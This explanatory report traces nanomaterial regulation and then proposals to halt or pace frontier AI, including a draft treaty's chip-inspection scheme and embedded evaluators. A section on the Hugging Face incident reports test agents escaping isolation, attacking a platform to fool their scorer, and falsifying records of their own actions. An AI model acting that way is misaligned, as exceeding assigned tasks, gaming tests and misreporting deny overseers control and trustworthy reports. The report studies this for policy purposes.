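| Britain | May 2008 | 9 submissions: 7 from industry, 2 from universities |
| Britain | December 2008 | 11 submissions: 9 from industry, 2 from universities |
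| United States, Basic Program | July 2008 | 16 companies and trade associations, 91 materials |
| United States, Basic Program | December 2008 | 29 companies and trade associations, 123 materials |
| United States, In-Depth Program | December 2008 | 4 companies |

But 123 materials were only a small part of the market. EPA compared its submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. It concluded that companies had not reported about 90% of the different nanomaterials that were probably on sale. Nearly two-thirds were still missing when several sizes of the same chemical were counted only once. EPA found 91 established chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of these and included reports of commercial production for only 15.

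These figures are rough. The catalogue included foreign suppliers and did not separate research samples from commercial products, which makes the gap look larger than it was. Both lists also left out some suppliers and products, which makes it look smaller. Still, the errors would have to be very large for a 90% gap to be consistent with good reporting.

The companies that responded mostly described their materials and how they used and handled them. Very few sent studies of toxicity or of what happens to the particles in the environment, the data EPA needed most. Many also marked information as confidential, so the agency could not publish it.

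All four volunteers for the In-Depth Program made carbon nanotubes or other carbon nanoparticles. Nanotube makers already faced compulsory review, so offering to do tests may have been less of a burden for them than for a company whose materials did not legally count as new. EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

EPA still called the programme a success so far. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) used the same numbers to argue that it was failing, emphasising that the agency had received reports on less than 10% of more than 1,000 materials.

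Compulsory review was meanwhile producing stronger results. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, companies filed more than 50 notices for nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals. For some of these, EPA required gloves and respirators, limited releases into the environment or ordered tests. In June 2009 it issued rules for 23 chemicals, including carbon nanotubes, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2009) reported. The rules required any company to notify EPA before using one of the chemicals in a way the agency had not reviewed. EPA soon withdrew the rules for two of the chemicals after an objection, and finished its rules for two kinds of nanotube in September 2010.

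### Codes for companies and researchers

Some organisations tried to regulate themselves. In 2005 the heads of the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense, later renamed the Environmental Defense Fund, published an article called "Let's Get Nanotech Right", whose title Bosso treats as typical of the period. Two years later their organisations released the Nano Risk Framework. A company that uses it works through six steps:

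1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its properties, its hazards and people's exposure to it over its whole life, from manufacture to disposal.
3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Work out how to manage them.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, and document the reasons.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives.

Where data are missing, the company has to assume a reasonable worst case or run the test. This gives it a reason to find out more, because a good result lets it relax the precautions. Under Defra's scheme, by contrast, a company that knew nothing about its product's toxicity could leave that part of the form blank and continue as before.

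DuPont tried the framework on three materials and decided not to use one of them, iron nanoparticles for cleaning up groundwater, until it knew more. DuPont's restraint is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, because the company had helped write the framework and had the toxicologists to apply it. A coalition of unions and campaigners that included the ETC Group rejected the framework before its final release. Its members objected that a company and one environmental group had designed the framework without them, and feared it would delay binding rules.

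In February 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research to member states, with seven principles that included precaution, sustainability and accountability. It advised researchers to avoid putting nano-objects into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics until their long-term safety had been studied, which amounts to a conditional moratorium on that research. It also wanted scientists to remain accountable for the effects of their work on future generations, and many scientists objected that they could not predict those effects. But the code was only a recommendation, so a researcher who ignored it broke no law and would lose money only if a funding body had made compliance a condition of its grants.

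### Why companies held back

During the 2006 consultation, many respondents warned Defra that companies would be very unlikely to submit anything that could help a competitor if it became public. Defra promised confidentiality, but officials might have to consider requests for the data under freedom of information law, and they could guarantee only that they would consult the company first. One respondent also warned that the amount of data requested might put companies off.

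Defra commissioned a study of how British nanotechnology companies handled social responsibility. In *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries*, Groves, Frater and colleagues (2009) looked at what 78 companies had published online and interviewed people at 15 firms and seven public bodies. The main obstacles they identified were the cost of voluntary measures, worries about intellectual property, a shortage of expertise and weak contact with regulators. Some companies saw no need to consult the public because customers would decide for themselves what to buy.

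Smaller companies were much less likely to publish anything online about their social responsibilities. Among the smallest, 86% had published nothing, as had 73% of small and medium-sized ones. This doesn't prove that they were careless. Most of the firms interviewed took precautions against workplace risks, as the law already required. They were much less consistent about risks later in a product's life, where the law required less.

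Companies also have an economic reason not to report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an industry has 100 companies and each report costs the company that files it £5,000 in staff time and commercial risk. Each report also makes future rules better informed, which is worth £20,000 to the industry, shared equally. A company that reports pays £5,000 and gets back £200 from its own report. If all 100 report, each pays £5,000 and gains £20,000. Every company could therefore prefer that everyone reports and still not report itself. Compulsory reporting solves this problem because competitors have to report as well.

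It would not win over a company that expected its own data to lead to restrictions. Such a company benefited from the lack of evidence, because Defra had said that it would not regulate without any.

Voluntary surveys still have the problem Defra had. In 2026 Cefas, a British government marine science agency, was still asking suppliers of offshore chemicals for information about nanomaterials that it had first requested the year before (Cefas 2026), though this is only one narrow sector.

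### The compulsory rules

Governments eventually required much of what they had first requested.

| Rule | In force | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| French national register | January 2013 | Declare each year any nanomaterial they make, import or distribute in quantities of at least 100 grams |
| EU cosmetics regulation | July 2013 | Label nanomaterials in the list of ingredients, and notify the Commission six months before selling most products that contain them |
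| US reporting rule | August 2017 | Report once on each nanoscale form of an existing chemical, including known uses, exposure and hazards |
| EU chemicals law (REACH) | January 2020 | Describe the nanoscale forms of registered chemicals and provide safety data on them |

In the first year of the French register, companies and other organisations made about 3,400 declarations covering roughly 500,000 tonnes of material. Britain's scheme had drawn 11 submissions in two years. The counts are not strictly comparable, because French distributors declare materials that manufacturers have already declared, and France's definition covers bulk products such as carbon black and silica that companies had sold for decades. But the difference is much too large for these factors to explain fully.

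Legal duties did not guarantee good data. France's health and safety agency later found many declarations too incomplete to use in assessing risks. When the REACH requirements began in 2020, the EU's chemicals agency received far fewer registrations of nanoscale forms than it had expected from the national registers. REACH applies only from one tonne a year, 10,000 times the French threshold, so a small producer of a potent material may not have to register. The American rule requires no new tests and exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million, although many specialist nanomaterial firms are small.

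All four rules were still in force in 2025, and the European ones had started to remove products from the market. The EU banned 12 nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of gold, silver, platinum and copper, after its scientific advisers raised safety concerns. Companies could not launch products containing them after February 2025, and shops had to stop selling them that November. But in July 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the six-month notice for cosmetics, as part of a plan to simplify chemicals law.

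Britain took the EU's rules on nanomaterials in cosmetics and chemicals into its own law when it left the union. It never made Defra's reporting scheme compulsory.

### Whether refusing the moratorium did harm

In its reply to a later inquiry into nanomaterials, the UK Government (2009) accepted that they might cause harm but agreed with the inquiry that there was no evidence they had. The lack of evidence offered limited reassurance, because the same document admitted that the tools for monitoring manufactured nanoparticles in the environment did not yet exist. The government therefore could not have detected much of the harm it was looking for.

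Carbon nanotubes were the most worrying case. In 2008 scientists at the University of Edinburgh injected certain forms of them into the abdomens of mice and saw reactions similar to those from some types of asbestos. The British authorities responded with more research and with guidance to employers on strict controls. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Asbestos-related cancer usually appears several decades after exposure, so it is still too early to be sure whether nanotubes harmed workers who handled them in the 2000s.

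The ETC Group's general argument about size has held up well. Regulators now accept that a safety test on a coarse powder may not apply to a finer one, and European law requires separate data. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring because its scientists could no longer rule out damage to DNA, partly because of the nanoparticles in it. But people had been eating it for decades, so a halt on *new* nanomaterials would not have removed it from food.

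Nothing on record suggests that a general moratorium would have prevented a disaster. Most nanomaterials have caused no known injury, and a halt would have delayed harmless products along with the few that regulators later restricted. The academies' plan to test each ingredient before sale would have caught those few with less disruption, and Europe eventually adopted a similar requirement for certain cosmetics, such as those with nanoscale sunscreen filters. The main loss came from the delay between 2004, when the academies recommended safety assessments and labels for nanoparticles in consumer products, and 2013, when the European rules on cosmetics took effect.

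### Whether the voluntary schemes prepared regulators

EPA argued that its programme had been useful even though most companies stayed away. Officials learned how to design a form for nanomaterials and what information companies were likely to have. They also found several companies that should already have filed compulsory notices for nanotubes or fullerenes, and followed up. In its interim report, EPA used the gaps left by the poor response to explain why it was considering using its legal powers to demand information and order tests.

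This is a reasonable defence of the first year, and Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley later judged the period as a whole favourably. But EPA took another eight years to issue its reporting rule, and it never completed a general testing rule. The agency already knew by January 2009 that companies were not reporting most of their materials, so whatever it learned from the programme after that cannot explain such a long wait.

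The French parliament created a duty to declare nanomaterials in 2010 without first trying a voluntary national scheme like the British or American one, and the register opened less than three years later. Voluntary reporting had already failed elsewhere, and French legislators may have learned from that. Even so, the French experience suggests that a government can write a workable rule without years of voluntary reporting of its own.

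The British scheme did less to prepare anyone. It received eleven submissions, too few to reveal much about an industry, and no compulsory register followed. Before the scheme began, the two academies had urged Defra to be ready to make reporting compulsory. Defra had promised to review the scheme every six months and to act quickly if it became clear that more controls were needed, but it never committed to a number of submissions below which it would require companies to report.

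## Calls to halt or ban frontier AI

The ETC Group called for a moratorium, and Bill Joy for relinquishment, which meant giving up dangerous knowledge as well as dangerous machines. Neither proposal became policy. Since 2023, campaigners and researchers have made similar demands about frontier AI. Some of these demands are much more specific than Joy's about what should stop, partly because the companies, their products and the chips they use already exist.

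### The six-month pause of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. (Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers and so determines what it can do.) It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. If the companies did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

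The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for would have left existing products on sale and let most AI research continue. Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before it exists, so *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. The institute thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and cited the Asilomar conference as a precedent.

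At Asilomar, though, the scientists depended on a public funder that could refuse to pay for forbidden experiments, while AI companies had private investors who wanted faster progress. The institute believed the companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors continued. A letter could not solve that problem, because each company still had to trust the others to stop.

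No company paused, and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, acknowledged a year later that companies had, if anything, sped up. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) pointed instead to new regulation, including an American order that developers share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the EU's AI Act. These were steps towards supervision, and it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to them. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

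Sceptics think the years since the letter have discredited it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) noted that people were still around and that American unemployment was only 4.3%. These facts count against predictions of a catastrophe within three years, but they reveal little about more capable systems. A month after the article appeared, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

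Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, refused to sign because he thought the letter was "asking for too little", as he wrote in TIME. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI smarter than people. Researchers at MIRI have since drafted a treaty that would require far more than the letter did.

### Four later proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

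Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed the call for a prohibition, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). On that reading, the burden of proof falls on developers rather than critics, and developers have to show that the technology is safe before they build it. But the signatories did not say who would enforce the prohibition or judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

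MIRI's draft treaty followed in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades.

In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026). In June he had called for an international treaty. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he wrote with colleagues in 2024, aimed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while governments set up international institutions and scientists learned how to control more powerful AI.

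On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. The full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- independent experts certify advanced models before release, including ways to contain them and shut them down;
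- companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, with criminal liability for executives;
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control;
- governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

These terms are more specific than the ETC Group's terms for nanomaterials, but several require new laws, so the halt would probably last for years.

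| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if companies did not act | The end of the period, preferably with shared safety rules ready |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
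| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the United States and China | A joint American and Chinese decision, probably after years of successful safety research |
| Miotti, 2024–2026 | Development of superintelligence | 20 years in the 2024 plan | Governments, under a treaty | New institutions and a science of controlling AI |
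| Civil society call, 2026 | Development, deployment and sale of frontier AI | Until the conditions hold | Governments, with pressure from investors | The five conditions above |

### How much each proposal would stop

The superintelligence statement and Miotti's prohibition resemble Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, since they would forbid one dangerous thing and let the rest of the field continue. But campaigners define superintelligence differently. According to Hardin, it means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Miotti (2025) set a higher bar in *The AI Ban We Need*, writing "all cognitive tasks". In the MIRI draft, superintelligence means AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

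None of these definitions would help an inspector, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence. A ban on only the finished system would come too late, so the ban has to apply earlier and will also forbid some harmless work.

Scher and colleagues set the training limit at 10²⁴ operations, where an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used three times as many to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The coalition's technical staff could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Although its stated target is narrow, the treaty would halt nearly all work on better general-purpose models.

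The civil society moratorium would affect users more, because it covers deployment and sale. The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models "that have the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". Companies would have to withdraw any existing model that fits this description. That could mean a handful of models or most of the leading products, depending on how regulators interpret "potential".

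The narrowest halt would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains better AI, which then does the same. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to stop it and to license other advanced systems. Like Kurzweil's rule against replicators that can live in the wild, a ban on self-improvement targets the process most likely to run out of control. It would be harder to enforce, because companies already use AI to write the software they use to build new models, and an inspector would have to decide how much help is too much.

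In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, appealed directly to researchers to stop working on general superintelligence, much as Joy had refused to work on nanotechnology. Drexler dismissed such refusals in 1986 because somebody else would do the work. Refusals might matter more in AI, at least until companies could train replacements. Scher and colleagues cite an Amazon research leader who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

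### Enforcing a halt by counting chips

Drexler doubted that inspectors could find a hidden assembler laboratory. Frontier AI is easier to find because training it takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on the computation used in training. The MIRI draft describes in detail how inspectors could enforce one:

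1. Within 120 days, each country registers every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and moves it to a declared site. (The H100 is a chip made by Nvidia for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)
2. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory onwards. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips and can destroy them only under supervision.
3. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They need physical access at first, because remote monitoring is not yet secure enough.
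4. Anyone may use up to 10²² operations to train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run after examining its code and data. Larger runs are illegal.

The draft's limit on unregistered chips helps enforce its limit on training. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them, the largest group that can go unregistered, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed they would reach 10²² operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the legal limit for a training run. A cheat might connect many small groups to train faster, so the draft forbids that too.

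Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips using sales records and electricity consumption. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site, but only after every member of the treaty's Executive Council had approved the inspection. At first the members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own spies to find out what was hidden there.

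If sanctions failed, a treaty member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, even in a country that had never joined. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

In 2002, Bostrom accepted pre-emptive attacks against dangerous nanotechnology. Scher and colleagues accept them against AI projects for a similar reason, that a single successful project anywhere could be fatal. They call military action a last resort. But a country outside the treaty has not agreed to its terms and may retaliate. If that country has nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start the kind of war that Gubrud feared a nanotechnology race could cause.

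### Why the treaty would also restrict research

Better algorithms could make a limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years somebody could match a 10²⁴-operation model with 10²² operations, which the treaty lets anyone use without permission. To remain equally strict, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the MIRI researchers consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

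Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialized chips.

They therefore propose to ban research into more capable general AI, though they say they are "not excited" about it. This is the part of the treaty closest to Joy's limits on knowledge. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to track through interviews and intelligence. They concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Drexler's objection to a worldwide ban still applies to those people.

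The draft treaty also becomes less adequate the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues thought it would work if countries adopted it in 2025. They warn that once AI can do much of the research itself, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If the treaty is worthwhile, that warning is a reason to act quickly, but it also makes it harder to believe that chip inspections could sustain a halt for decades.

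### Who would cheat

Scher and colleagues accept Drexler's point that a ban in one country mostly helps its rivals. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They think both governments would have to join, then use access to AI as a reward and sanctions as a threat to get nearly every other country to follow.

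Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Ralston makes the same point about competition with China, writing that there is little benefit in finishing first "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff". This is a good answer to the arms race objection if governments believe it. Drexler, by contrast, assumed that whoever built the first assembler could control it and use it to dominate others. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first and has no reason to cheat on a ban.

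A government still has a reason to cheat on the treaty if it thinks its own engineers can control the technology, or if it wants AI somewhat better than the treaty allows, perhaps for cyberattacks, and intends to stop well short of superintelligence. Rivals may also doubt the motives of people who ask them to stop. The Fudan article noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

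Miotti has cited the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a precedent. It shows countries can cooperate against a shared threat. But the treaty worked even though some companies broke it, and a ban on superintelligence would need much better compliance, for the reason Bostrom gave about replicators.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Ralston expects advanced AI to save lives, but he thinks specialised systems can provide many of the benefits, as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do. He adds that people have barely begun to use the general models they already have. The MIRI draft would leave most of those models available, so people would mainly lose future improvements. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, along with losses for industry and financial markets, but consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the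 chance is far smaller, or that a halt would barely reduce it, could reasonably prefer the benefits of continued development.

Building better defences would avoid these losses. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than defence, and that defenders may be too slow even where they could eventually win. They list advanced nanotechnology among the new dangers a superintelligence might create.

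Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a ban would give governments too much power. According to a Marketing AI Institute article on the 2025 statement, he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He thinks governments would have to set up an official body to build it, and governments already have armies and police. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

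Bengio hopes that before anyone builds a superintelligence, scientists can work out how to design AI that cannot harm people. That would partly answer Ball, but the MIRI proposal comes close to confirming his prediction, because one of its suggested conditions for lifting the ban is a "globally-monitored AI development project".

Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because a company might build an aligned superintelligence (one that does what its makers intend) and leave one to ten people in control of it. This danger is serious, but it is in tension with their main argument, that developers are not on track to align a superintelligence at all. The more likely that is to be true, the less they need to worry about a company controlling one. Ball's concern about governments is also more immediate, since officials would start monitoring chips and researchers as soon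 as the treaty began.

### What governments had done by December 2026

No government had adopted any of these halts by early December 2026. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026).

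At the United Nations that week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. In November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, described a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all", without calling for a halt.

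A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, suggested that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other countries to do the same. Such a law would cover the London laboratories of Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. But Google could move the work to California, so the ban would be useful mainly as an example to other countries.

The September leaders also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached certain capability levels. Such a body could later help supervise a halt. But neither the United States nor China signed, and Scher and colleagues think a halt needs both.

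## Plans to slow and supervise frontier AI

Pacing means slowing improvements in AI capabilities, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. In a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to do this. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once.

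The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They didn't specify the tools, but an obvious example would be ways of checking how companies use their chips, like those in the MIRI draft treaty.

Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They have a good deal of influence over how fast their companies move, so it's striking that they asked for outside help. The request was also easy to make, because it committed none of them to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

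### The attack on Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and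 succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact confidential information. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that one of those agents had taken part in the hack. The investigators did not think it had deceived them but could not confirm this.

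Ajeya Cotra told Axios that focusing on more secure test environments was a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months. She wanted companies, researchers and governments to agree on rules and enforce them uniformly.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take control of computers across the whole internet. He wrote that less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

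Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense", because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models that misbehaved in informative ways, and he thought even a year or two more to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

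This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but less convincing for institutions. Even with the models of 2023, companies and outside experts could have started writing the shared safety rules that the Future of Life Institute wanted. Three years later, Amodei was himself proposing outside evaluators and common standards, and had signed a statement saying that the world lacked the tools for a slowdown.

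His argument also implies that the best time to slow down is after models have become dangerous enough to learn from but before they can cause a catastrophe. That period may be short, and nobody can be sure when it ends.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The first of Amodei's three steps was for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He thought they were essential to any slowdown because without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it had kept its word.

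Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for competitors. In October it gave six METR staff such access, according to its announcement *An update on independent evaluators*. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

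Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks the comparison with banks leaves out the most important part, which is that the government requires bank supervision and can impose heavy fines (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). A company that invites an evaluator in can also ask them to leave. Karpf also wondered who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning much less would be tempted to apply and might hesitate to annoy a future employer. He expected their relationship with AI companies to be closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved misleading accounts, with the energy company Enron.

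METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for such assessments. But its report on OpenAI contains some evidence for Karpf's view. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions and, to their credit, disclosed the pressure. A bank examiner would have less reason to feel that pressure because examiners have a legal right of entry.

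Amodei answers that good practices spread even without a law, because companies compete for recruits and customers who care about safety. He calls this a "race to the top". OpenAI's agreements a month after Anthropic's are consistent with this, though OpenAI had also just had a very public failure and had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this strategy to work well, which encourages everyone else to race too. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

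### The antitrust suit

The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.

Less than a week later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then get worse products or pay more.

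Executives can separately say they favour slowing down without having agreed to anything, and the subscribers would have to show an agreement. The law is a bigger obstacle to what Amodei wanted next, a pact between companies to limit progress, because that would plainly be an agreement. He had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for the waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

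Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies would not have to negotiate with their competitors if Congress required all of them to wait before using a new model.

### Slowing down without losing to China

The third step was to coordinate as far as possible with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei doubted that this would be easy to verify. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, block Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect American models from theft. These measures would preserve the American lead, which could then be used partly for safety work. Drexler had a similar plan for the democracies that he hoped would build the first assembler.

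The two halves of the plan work against each other. Chinese officials have long condemned American chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back, so Beijing can easily dismiss an invitation to slow down together when it comes with a promise to keep China behind. Rivals who distrust each other can still cooperate in some ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help in an emergency, but it does not limit anyone's research.

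Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks Amodei relies too little on an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

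Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He believes careful companies can make the risks very small, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Lifland therefore disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. An American slowdown might be enough if a year or two of extra research would solve most of the problem, but if that would take ten years, the United States would lose its lead long before the work was done.

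### Five principles for a law

Amodei's sequel appeared on 30 November, a few weeks after elections that gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. He proposed that any law on frontier AI should have at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. They publicly disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
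2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
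5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

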